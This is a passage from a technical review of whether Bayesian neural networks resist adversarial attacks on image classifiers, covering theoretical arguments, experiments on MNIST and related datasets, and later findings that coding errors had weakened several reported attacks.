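Continuity guarantees only that each radius is greater than zero. Calculating a minimum radius requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it stays above 0.9 for a distance of at least $0.1/L$. An attack that changes every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves the image 2.8 units, so $L$ would have to be below about 0.036 to guarantee that the attacked image stays in its ball.

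Ordinary networks lose accuracy over much shorter distances. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of MNIST digits. On average, the nearest error was only 1.3 units from a digit. Gal and Smith hypothesize that how steep a BNN's output is relates to how uncertain the BNN is.

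The theorem still holds when the balls are small, but it is less useful because the fifth premise also applies to valid inputs outside the balls. A neatly written 7 outside them gets the same high uncertainty as a picture of a shoe. In the extreme case, a model that rejects everything except exact copies of its training images has no adversarial examples, and Gal and Smith call this kind of robustness trivial. To avoid it, they need the third premise, that the balls cover all valid inputs.

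### Who knows the invariances?

Label-preserving transformations of digits include slight shifts and thicker strokes, but not half-turns, because a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. The formal definition is much broader and admits any transformation that leaves the label probabilities of the training inputs unchanged. This includes a rule that replaces one particular 7 with a completely different 7 and leaves every other image alone. A network that is invariant to all such rules must give every valid 7 the same output as the 7s it was trained on. The third premise therefore requires a perfect classifier of valid images.

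Gal and Smith accept that it is very difficult to say which transformations preserve the label in real data. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) add that it is unclear how to check the conditions in practice.

The reply is that accuracy can be evidence that a model has the required invariance. If the data are unambiguous and a model makes no errors on them, it gives $x$ and any label-preserving transformation of $x$ the same label, so it has the invariance almost everywhere. Gal and Smith's dropout BNN classified more than 99% of the MNIST test set correctly, which they take as a sign that real architectures capture sensible invariances. But the argument holds only if the error rate is exactly zero, and even a tiny error rate has very different implications.

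### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues designed a dataset to study this difference. The inputs are points in a 500-dimensional space, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. There is no noise, and the right answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. Next they attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point after every step, so that it stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors are as typical of the data as any other points on the sphere,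 so nobody can recognise them by their position.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that any classifier has this problem unless its error rate is extremely small. If it is right on a share $q$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10 of an average point. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million only extends this to about 0.23. The reason is that almost all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a small region of errors is near most of the other points.

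The bound holds for any set of points, including those that a BNN rejects as too uncertain. If the BNN rejects 1% of the inner sphere, an average point is within about 0.10 of a rejected one. An attacker can then raise the uncertainty with a small change, even if the BNN never gives a confident wrong answer.

A second network in the same study was highly accurate despite learning the wrong invariances. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if and only if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, more than 300 coefficients were outside this range, yet its estimated error rate was below one in 10 billion. The error in each coefficient is small, and these errors average out for a random point, but an attacker moves the point along the axes where they add up. Low test error is therefore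 weak evidence for the third premise.

Gal and Smith's answer is to build the rotational symmetry into the network, so that its output depends only on a point's distance from the centre. One training point per sphere is then enough to classify both spheres. They reason through what different ideal models would do:

- An ordinary network with the symmetry makes no errors on the spheres, but it may be confident about points far from both.
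- A BNN without the symmetry makes no confident errors, but it rejects nearly every valid point that it was not trained on.
- A BNN with the symmetry has neither problem.

A nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects any point too far from its training data behaves like the BNN without the symmetry. Gal and Smith note that the theorem is therefore not specific to Bayesian methods. They prefer BNNs partly because a fixed distance threshold can be too strict in one part of the space and too lax in another. They also argue that training an ordinary network with a third class for "neither sphere" would not work, because it would need examples at infinitely many radii.

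### What a real posterior does on the spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, ran the corresponding experiment with only 1,000 training points. They used logistic regression on the squared coordinates, a model simple enough for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes HMC. To attack the model, they searched for the point on a sphere with the highest averaged probability for the wrong class, then scored that point with 1,000 new weight samples.

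| Method | Average probability of the correct class, new points | Highest probability of the wrong class | The same with new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with a symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

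With a threshold of 0.9, the attack found adversarial examples for the single model and the ensemble but none for the other three. The MCMC model's robustness came with slightly lower confidence on valid points, as expected of a BNN that lacks the symmetry. Much of the attack's effect on this model depended on the particular weight samples, since the probability of the wrong class fell from 0.558 to 0.205 when the samples changed.

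The last row uses a prior in which all the weights share an unknown common mean. This prior favours boundaries that treat every axis alike, as a sphere does. With it, the model was again fully confident on valid points, and the attack could not make the wrong class the more probable one. This is strong support for the theorem's claim that a BNN needs both the right posterior and the right symmetry. However, Bekasov and Murray chose this prior because they already knew the shape of the correct boundary, and their model had no hidden layers.

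### The test on Manifold MNIST

To make Manifold MNIST, Gal and Smith trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST and kept the codes of the 0s, 1s and 4s. They placed a small Gaussian bump on every code and used the sum of the bumps as the new dataset's true distribution. They then drew 5,000 codes from it and decoded them into training images. The probability of any image can be estimated by averaging over latent codes. Some of the images are blends of two digits, so the dataset violates the premise that the data are unambiguous.

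The first test was an attack on an ordinary convolutional network. As the attack changed an image, that image became less probable under the true distribution, even while it still looked like the original digit. In this dataset, adversarial images did lie away from the training data.

In the second test, Gal and Smith trained a BNN with HMC and measured its mutual information on a regular grid of decoded latent codes. Mutual information was strongly correlated with low probability, as the fifth premise requires. But every image on the grid came from the decoder, and an attack on the pixels quickly produces images that no decoder would, so the correlation doesn't show directly how uncertainty behaves in the directions that attackers use. Dropout networks, tested on ordinary MNIST, had gaps in their uncertainty far from the data.

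In the third test, Gal and Smith attacked the HMC network itself with MIM, a variant of repeated FGSM with momentum that had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. They drew a new weight sample for every gradient and compared the attack with random noise of the same size. "Changed" is the share of images for which the perturbation changed the predicted label from the true one to a wrong one.

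| Network | Budget | Changed by attack | Changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

MIM did little better than noise against HMC, so Gal and Smith conclude that attacks fail against it. At the larger budget, the attack changed nearly every label the ordinary network predicted and left that network almost certain of its wrong answers, while the HMC network became less certain.

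The results for random noise are less favorable to the HMC network. At the larger budget, noise changed 23% of its labels, compared with 3% of the ordinary network's, and raised the HMC network's entropy almost as much as the attack did. The HMC network seems to become uncertain under any disturbance of this size, as one would expect if the balls are small. At the smaller budget, the ordinary network's entropy after the attack was also nearly as high as the HMC network's.

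A gradient from a single weight sample is a noisy estimate of the averaged prediction's gradient, so a stronger attack might have done better. Average entropy also doesn't show how uncertain the network was about the images it got wrong, which are the ones that matter for the theorem.

### Gradients that cancel

A separate argument for robustness does not need the network to be uncertain at all. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, claim that in an idealised limit the gradient an attacker follows averages out to zero:

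$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

The limit has unlimited training data and a network large enough to represent any function it needs. The data lie on a smooth surface, the data manifold, which has fewer dimensions than the pixel space. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. With unlimited data, every sampled network has zero loss everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface doesn't change the loss, so any gradient must point straight off it.
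2. For every network that tilts one way off the surface, there is another that makes the same predictions on the surface and tilts the opposite way. One can construct it by adding a function that is zero on the surface, and a large enough network can represent the result.
3. Both networks fit the data equally well. If the prior doesn't favour either, they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

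The argument holds exactly for the corner pixels of MNIST, which are always black. Flipping the sign of all the weights attached to one of these pixels doesn't change the network's fit to the data, and with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the flipped network is exactly as probable as the original. Brightening the pixel pushes the two networks' outputs in opposite directions, and their slopes cancel.

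For other directions the third step is incomplete. It shows that an opposite network exists, but the average is zero only if the networks that tilt each way also take up equal shares of the posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues, including all six researchers from the original 2020 paper, later described its result as a conjecture. They prove it for infinitely wide BNNs, which behave like Gaussian processes, assuming that the data manifold is a flat subspace. The black corner pixels fit this assumption, but the many shapes of a handwritten 7 hardly form a flat subspace.

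The first step also has a problem. The usual losses are never negative, so a point with zero loss is a minimum. If the loss is differentiable there, each network's gradient is already zero, so there is nothing to cancel. The argument makes more sense as a claim about the slopes of the networks' outputs, or about networks whose loss is small but not zero.

Even if the slopes cancel, the averaged prediction can change a short distance away. Suppose half the posterior gives the correct class a probability of $\sigma(4+4t)$ and the other half $\sigma(4-4t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $t$ is the distance from the data surface. At $t=0$ both halves give 98%, and the average has a slope of zero. At $t=2$ one half gives nearly 100% and the other 2%, so the average is 51% and the mutual information is about 0.93 bits. An attack has no gradient to follow if it starts exactly at $t=0$,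 but it does if it starts slightly to either side.

In this example the average never falls below 50%, so the disagreement produces uncertainty instead of a confident mistake. The argument does not guarantee this in general. It matches slopes at a single point, and further away most of the networks could still switch to the same wrong class. The errors on the two spheres show another gap, because they lie on the data surface itself, where the theory assumes zero loss. Training on fifty million points was not enough to reach that limit.

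### Evidence for the cancellation

Carbone and colleagues averaged the gradients of networks sampled from BNNs trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The gradients of single networks were far from zero, but the averages shrank with more samples and settled near zero at about 100. They shrank faster with HMC than with variational inference. Carbone and colleagues note that this does not prove robustness, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which can be informative even when the gradient is tiny.

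They therefore compared FGSM and PGD with a perturbation that moves every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The figures are the percentages of 500 images that the BNN still classified correctly.

| Dataset and method | Random | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

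Random changes did more damage than either attack in three of the four cases. This fits the claim that the gradients carry little information, but it also shows that the attacks missed errors within the budget. PGD, normally the stronger attack, did less damage than FGSM in three cases. Both attacks used the average of the sampled networks' losses, which can be a weaker target than the loss of their averaged prediction.

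In a further test on more than 1,000 networks, more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, while more accurate ordinary networks were less robust. On MNIST, more accurate networks trained with variational inference also tended to be less robust.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never reach the limit and that nobody can rigorously measure how close they are. Their 2020 experiments also left out attacks that don't use gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues added such attacks and found BNNs substantially more robust than ordinary networks. However, Feng and colleagues later broke HMC-trained networks with relatively simple attacks.

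## Whether adversarial examples and high-uncertainty inputs coincide

Adversarial examples and high-uncertainty inputs can fail to coincide in two independent ways. An attack optimized only to cause errors may produce an image on which the BNN's sampled networks agree, in which case a user couldn't catch it by checking the uncertainty score. Searching only for high uncertainty may not reveal errors either, because the BNN may still classify the resulting image correctly.

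### Where the two searches part

In a two-class problem, both searches start with exactly the same step. Let $\bar p$ be the averaged probability of the correct class, $L$ the logarithmic loss and $H$ the predictive entropy. Then

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{\bar p}\,\nabla_x \bar p, \qquad \nabla_x H = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}\right)\nabla_x \bar p$$

While $\bar p$ is above 50%, the logarithm is negative, so both gradients are negative multiples of $\nabla_x \bar p$. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so one step to raise the loss produces the same image as one step to raise the entropy. Once $\bar p$ falls below 50%, the logarithm is positive, and further steps to raise the entropy move the input back towards the boundary, while steps to raise the loss continue to lower $\bar p$.

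Suppose the averaged probability of the correct class is $\sigma(4-s)$ after an attack has moved the image a distance $s$. At $s=0$ this probability is 98% and the entropy is 0.13 bits. An attack that stops at $s=5$ causes an error, but the entropy is 0.84 bits, so a detector would probably flag the image. If the attack continues to $s=8$, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 98% and the entropy returns to 0.13 bits.

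With more classes, the predictive entropy still has to rise along the path. Where the top class changes, two classes are tied for the highest probability and neither can exceed 50%, so the entropy is at least 1 bit. Mutual information doesn't have to rise, because it is zero along the whole path if all the sampled networks give the same probabilities at every point.

The network's uncertainty about an adversarial example therefore depends largely on how far past the decision boundary the attack moved it. This matters for the early experiments because several of them used attacks with only a single step.

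### Early evidence that attacks raise uncertainty

In 2017 Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples by the variance of a dropout network's outputs. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested this and other detectors the same year. Smith and Gal later described the dropout method as a partial exception in their survey where every other defence failed, but Feng and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner broke it.

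Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, aimed to make Monte Carlo dropout understate uncertainty less. Ordinary variational inference penalises an approximation for including weights that are implausible under the posterior, but not for leaving out plausible ones. Li and Gal's training objective has a parameter $\alpha$ that shifts this balance. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary variational inference, while $\alpha = 1$ encourages the approximation to cover more of the posterior.

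The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and were trained on MNIST. Each dropout prediction averaged ten samples. One attack was a single FGSM step of up to 0.5 per pixel. At a step of 0.2, the ordinary network confidently misclassified a 7 that was still easy to read. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their predictive entropy was high and kept rising as the step grew. The other attack took 40 steps of 0.01 towards the label "0". By the end, the ordinary network classified a 7 as a 0 with high confidence, while the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. When a dropout network did become confident, the image had come to look like a 0, so it was hardly an adversarial example any more.

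Li and Gal present these results as initial and say much more research is needed. They also note that some attacks keep the change small, so the image may stay within the region of the training data. Although they describe the uncertainty as epistemic, the score they report is predictive entropy, which would also rise if the dropout samples all gave equally uncertain predictions.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four Bayesian methods on MNIST. Three were variational, including Monte Carlo dropout and the mean-field version, and the fourth updates its approximation one training example at a time. They attacked the averaged prediction with FGSM, using 100 weight samples to compute the gradient. As the allowed perturbation grew, accuracy fell quickly, and predictive entropy, variation ratio and mutual information all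 rose well above their values on clean digits. The same happened when they created the adversarial digits on a separate, ordinary network.

Random Gaussian noise also raised all three scores, although it took much more noise to damage accuracy. Rawat and colleagues plotted mutual information against the probability of the predicted class. The plot for adversarial digits with a budget of 0.5 looked very similar to the plot for digits with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They concluded that BNNs treat adversarial images as lying away from the training data.

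That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the attacked digits lay far from the training data in any ordinary sense. FGSM also takes only one step, and entropy has to rise near the decision boundary whatever causes the error. The networks also weren't reliably uncertain far from the data. One of the four was very confident about random images that matched MNIST only in the average and spread of their pixels.

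### Mutual information against entropy

Smith and Gal argued that earlier work had overlooked the choice of uncertainty score. They took 3,000 pairs of MNIST test digits from different classes and averaged each pair twice, once in pixel space and once in the latent space of an autoencoder. The pixel average superimposes one digit on the other, which looks like nothing in the training set. The latent average gives a plausible digit between the two classes. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of image. Mutual information peaked for the superimposed digits but hardly changed for the plausible ones. If adversarial examples lie away from real images, mutual information should detect them without also flagging every ambiguous digit.

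They then tested how well uncertainty separates adversarial images from clean and randomly noisy ones, using larger photographs of cats and dogs. They added dropout and a new output layer after it to a network trained on ImageNet, and used 20 dropout samples. The score below is the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image has higher uncertainty than a random clean or noisy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. BIM is repeated FGSM, and MIM is BIM with momentum. The budget is on a scale of 0 to 255.

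| Attack | Budget | Labels changed | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM | 5 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| MIM | 5 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| FGSM | 10 | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| BIM | 10 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| MIM | 10 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Only mutual information was useful. The entropy AUC of 0.07 means that adversarial photographs nearly always had lower entropy than the others. The repeated attacks had evidently pushed them well past the decision boundary, which the single FGSM step had not done. A detector that flagged low entropy would have scored 0.93, better than mutual information, but an attacker could defeat it by stopping earlier.

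In this experiment the network seems easier to attack with dropout on, although Smith and Gal write that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. BIM with a budget of 5 changed 90% of the labels with dropout on and 76% with the same weights and dropout off.

### Errors in the experiments

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness. In the cats-and-dogs experiment they found three errors:

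- The network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, ran in training mode. They used the statistics of the current batch, and the code scored clean, noisy and adversarial photographs separately. The uncertainty could therefore depend on which group an image belonged to.
- The code that made the noisy photographs cut off pixel values at 0 and 1, although the scale ran to about 255. This erased most of the content, so the noisy images looked much alike and had very low mutual information.
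- The attack applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, and applying it again to the probabilities flattens them. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% comes out as 23%.

The damaged noisy images could explain the whole result for mutual information. If they made up half of the non-adversarial images and all scored below the adversarial ones, the AUC of 0.73 for BIM would be the average of 1.00 on the noisy half and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the clean half.

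The double softmax probably mattered less here because with two classes it only rescales the gradient, so in exact arithmetic an attack that uses the gradient's sign takes the same steps.

After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a budget of 10. They rejected the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, which should rise as more images are rejected. With ten steps of PGD, it stayed flat or fell, and mutual information did no better than entropy. With 40 steps, the gradients began to vanish, so they attacked the network with dropout switched off, then took another 40 steps from the result that lowered the uncertainty. This reduced the BNN's accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector completely.

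Feng and colleagues found related problems in the experiments by Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues on gradients that cancel. That code also applied softmax twice and attacked the average loss. The networks' raw outputs were so large that the gradient was rounded to zero for many images. Feng and colleagues divided these outputs by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the attacked digits on the unaltered network. On MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy under PGD was 2.2%, compared with the 97.0% originally reported. For variational inference it was 0.1%, compared with 93.8%.

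The comparison is inexact because the original figures used a budget of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues report breaking the networks at 0.3. But the conclusion also holds at 0.1. At that budget, Feng and colleagues' own HMC network for FashionMNIST classified only 6.7% of images correctly under PGD, whereas Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% for theirs. Feng and colleagues argue that the theory about infinitely large networks and unlimited data doesn't explain the robustness seen in the experiments, but they don't dispute the theory itself.

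The attack on a single sampled network, mentioned earlier, was part of a test of a regularisation method by Zhang and colleagues. Its PGD step was also thousands of times larger than the budget, so every step jumped to the edge of the permitted range. With the errors fixed, PGD at a budget of 0.3 reduced accuracy to 0.04%, down from the original 3.6%. The corrected figure matters less here than the original, because the network was never robust at the standard budget.

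Most of these mistakes weaken an attack without causing an error message, and a weak attack looks the same as a strong defence. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the gradients never vanish during the attack, and increasing the perturbation budget until the network fails. On MNIST, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit grey, so if accuracy is still high there, something is wrong with the attack. If the network doesn't fail, one can also attack an ordinary network with weights taken from the posterior.

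### Four kinds of BNN on three tasks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two forms of variational inference, the usual mean-field version and a function-space version. The function-space version chooses a distribution over the functions that networks compute, and they describe it as the state of the art among approximate methods.

The first task was ordinary classification. The second was detection, where half the test images were clean and half adversarial. The third mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, such as digits and clothes, and the attacker altered only the unfamiliar ones to lower their uncertainty.

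For detection, they used FGSM, PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+. PGD+ takes 40 steps to raise the loss, then 40 more to lower the predictive entropy, staying within the original budget throughout. It uses the network's own prediction as the label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct one. In their trials, this worked better than 80 steps on the loss alone or a weighted sum of the two objectives.

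The second and third tasks use the same score. The detector rejects the most uncertain 0%, 1%, ..., 99% of the images, and the score is the average accuracy on those that remain. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial one incorrectly, a random detector scores 50%. Feng and colleagues give the best and worst possible scores as 87.5% and 12.5%, but they treat the accuracy curve as a straight line. If a perfect detector rejects a share $r$ of the images, accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$ until no adversarial images remain, so the best and worst scores are actually about 84% and 16%.

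The results below are for MNIST with a budget of 0.3. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Detection, FGSM | Detection, PGD | Detection, PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.6 | 0.6 | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
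| Function-space variational inference | 41.9 | 0.6 | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |

PGD caused errors on nearly every digit, as it does for an ordinary network. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the BNNs were also only 4% to 7% accurate under PGD, and Feng and colleagues found no significant advantage over ordinary networks. They also tried smaller budgets with the two variational methods and again saw no marked advantage. In a 2021 thesis, Arno Blaas had already compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

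The PGD column for detection is the most direct evidence on whether ordinary adversarial examples have high uncertainty. The attacker tried only to cause errors, not to evade the detector. Even so, three of the four networks did much worse than random rejection, which means they were more certain about the adversarial digits than about the clean ones. Under FGSM, uncertainty was no lower than for clean digits, and detection worked fairly well. (Some FGSM scores exceed 84% because the networks still classified some of the attacked digits correctly.) We would expect this pattern if FGSM leaves many images near the decision boundary and PGD moves them well past it. The pattern also explains much of the optimism in the 2017 results.

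HMC is an exception on MNIST, where its detection score was 63% under PGD and 60% under PGD+, both clearly above the 50% for random rejection. Feng and colleagues describe detection as failing for all methods, which is too strong for this case, although a detector about a third of the way from random to perfect is a weak defence. On FashionMNIST, the HMC network's score fell to 48% under PGD and 41% under PGD+, while the other three methods scored 24% to 29% under PGD+. The networks for CIFAR-10, where HMC would have taken too much computation, scored about 20%.

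So the method closest to the true posterior was also the one whose uncertainty was hardest to manipulate, as Gal and Smith's reasoning would predict. It is unclear how close it was. The only HMC settings that Feng and colleagues list take 200 draws of 20 gradient steps each and discard the first half. That is 4,000 steps in total, whereas the large study by Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 for each sample. The listed settings gave an accuracy of about 96%, but the HMC network in the table had 99.3%, so it may have been run for longer. The HMC networks were also small, with about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger ones would behave.

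They used predictive entropy in all their tests. They saw no advantage for mutual information, but their evidence for this comes from the dropout network for cats and dogs. An adversarial digit with very low entropy must also have very low mutual information, but it could still have more than a clean digit, which has hardly any. These results therefore don't show whether mutual information would have helped the HMC network.

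### Does raising uncertainty cause errors?

Changing an input to increase the network's uncertainty, without using the label, often changes the prediction. *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) replaced the loss in FGSM and BIM with the variance of the class probabilities across 50 dropout samples. The classifier under attack was the same network with dropout switched off.

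They compared two ways of running the repeated uncertainty attack. Version A stops as soon as the predicted label changes. Version B reverses direction at that point and uses the remaining steps to lower the uncertainty, aiming for a confident wrong prediction. A hybrid attack adds a step up the loss gradient to each step up the uncertainty gradient, and also stops when the label changes. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded.

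| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.15 | FashionMNIST, budget 0.05 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, loss | 47.3 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| FGSM, uncertainty | 47.8 | 62.7 | 69.8 |
| BIM, loss | 82.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| BIM, uncertainty, version A | 75.7 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| BIM, uncertainty, version B | 65.1 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| BIM, hybrid | 85.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The CIFAR-10 budget is one-fortieth of the usual size. Tuna and colleagues had enlarged the photographs from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, giving an attack 49 times as many values to change, which may partly explain why such a small budget was enough.

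With a single step, the two gradients were about equally effective. Their signs also largely matched, at 693 of the 784 pixels for one 7 from MNIST and at 639 for another digit. Softmax variance measures disagreement, so the identity for predictive entropy in a two-class problem doesn't apply exactly, but the signs match often enough to suggest that both searches mainly moved toward the nearest boundary.

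The pixels where the two gradients disagreed could still matter. For the second digit, the highest loss was 0.29 along the loss gradient and 0.81 along the uncertainty gradient, and only the uncertainty gradient led to a misclassification. The loss gradient at a point reliably shows how to increase the loss only for small changes, so a slightly different direction can increase it more over larger ones. Tuna and colleagues also offer a broader explanation, that the loss inherits the errors of an imperfect model and that uncertainty corrects for them. This is less convincing because the uncertainty comes from the same model.

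The hybrid attack may succeed simply because it is much like an attack with a doubled step size. Each hybrid step moves a pixel twice as far as a step of either attack alone if the two signs agree, and doesn't move it if they disagree. On one image of a 6, the separate attacks succeeded at the fourth step and the hybrid at the second, which is what doubling the step size would do. Comparing the hybrid with a loss attack that also takes double steps would show how much the uncertainty adds.

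Version A checks the predicted label after every step and stops at the first change. Its 76% to 86% success rates therefore show that increasing the uncertainty usually changes the label at some point, but not how the network would have classified the images at maximum uncertainty.

Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021), in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, use uncertainty to decide where to alter an image. A second network, the mask model, marks a subset of the image's values, and an ordinary attack may then change only those. The mask model learns from three terms at once:

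$$\max_\omega\;\Big( I(\omega\odot x) + \max_{x'} L(x', y) - \lambda\,\|\omega\|_1 \Big)$$

Here $\omega$ is the mask, with a 1 for each value that may change and a 0 for the rest, and $I(\omega \odot x)$ is the mutual information for the image with everything outside the mask set to black. The middle term is the loss after the attack, and the last term keeps the mask small.

The unrestricted attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 BNN from 89.6% to zero and changed 99% of the values. With the mask, it reduced accuracy to 0.1% and changed 63% of the values. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 74.9% to zero with or without the mask, but the mask reduced the share of changed values from 99% to 44%. An attack that shifts colours was much weaker, leaving the CIFAR-10 BNN with an accuracy of 83.4% without the mask and 85.2% with it.

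These results show that an attacker can leave much of an image unchanged, but they are weak evidence about uncertainty. The loss term causes the errors, as in an ordinary attack. The mutual information is computed for a partly blacked-out image, which is not one of the images the network has to classify, and the main results do not compare the chosen masks with masks chosen at random or by the loss alone.

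### High uncertainty and the right answer

An uncertainty score depends on the predicted probabilities, not on which class is correct. Suppose 60% of a BNN's posterior gives "7" a probability of 99% and "1" the rest, and the other 40% does the reverse. The mutual information is 0.89 bits out of a possible 1. The averaged prediction is "7", with a probability of about 60%, and the score is the same whether the image is a 7 or a 1. With ten classes, a BNN that gives the correct digit 11% and divides the remainder evenly among the others still answers correctly, even though its predictive entropy is almost the highest possible.

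The most uncertain point may also lie some way from the decision boundary. In a two-class problem, predictive entropy always peaks on the boundary, so a search that maximizes it ends with the two classes tied, and the last step determines the predicted class more or less by chance. Disagreement between sampled networks can peak elsewhere. Tuna and colleagues picture this disagreement as a hill. The search can reach the top without causing an error if the top is on the original class's side of the boundary, but if the top is on the other side, the search causes an error on the way up.

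The results for version B give some support to this picture. After the label had changed, the attack started to lower the uncertainty. If the image had already passed the point of peak uncertainty, this moved it further into the wrong class. If the peak was still ahead, this moved it back the way it had come, and it could regain its original label. Version B succeeded less often than version A on all three datasets, by 4 to 13 percentage points, so for some images the peak evidently lay beyond the boundary.

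In other cases, raising the mutual information never causes an error. In the earlier example of slopes that cancel, the averaged probability of the correct class never falls below 50%, so an attacker can bring the mutual information close to its maximum of 1 bit without changing the BNN's answer.

### The four combinations

All four combinations of uncertainty and correctness occur. If any wrong answer counts, confident or not, an adversarial example can fall in either cell of the right-hand column below. The theorem that an ideal BNN has no adversarial examples rules out only confident mistakes, so a misread digit with high uncertainty would not contradict it. The garbage image, which comes from Smith and Gal's search of latent codes, has no correct label, so every confident answer to it is wrong.

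| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | A neatly written 7 from the MNIST test set | A 7 that PGD has pushed far past the boundary, or a garbage image that a dropout network confidently calls a 2 |
| High uncertainty | An oddly written 7 that 60% of the sampled networks call a 7 and 40% call a 1 | A 7 after one large FGSM step, which Li and Gal's dropout networks misread with high predictive entropy |

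## Inputs that are wrong or unfamiliar yet receive low uncertainty

Some inputs should make a BNN uncertain but don't, such as a digit that the network misreads or an image that contains no digit. In either case, a user who checks the uncertainty score has no reason to distrust the prediction. Some of these inputs exist because the approximate posterior misses part of the disagreement among plausible networks. An attacker only has to find these, but has to build others.

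### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

Gal and Smith repeated their latent-grid test on ordinary MNIST to compare the mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout with that from HMC. HMC gave high mutual information far from the codes of real digits. Dropout mostly did too, but in some regions, which Gal and Smith call holes, its mutual information was close to zero. The two methods' scores were correlated across the whole grid, so a summary statistic would not have revealed the holes.

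An input far from the training data can receive low uncertainty even when the dropout samples differ more there. Let $t$ be the distance from the training digits in some direction, and suppose that each dropout sample gives "7" a probability of $\sigma(4+at)$, where the slope $a$ varies between samples from 1 to 1.5. At $t=0$, all the samples give "7" a probability of 98%. At $t=10$, the values inside the logistic function range from 14 to 19, but every sample gives "7" more than 99.999%, so the mutual information is practically zero.

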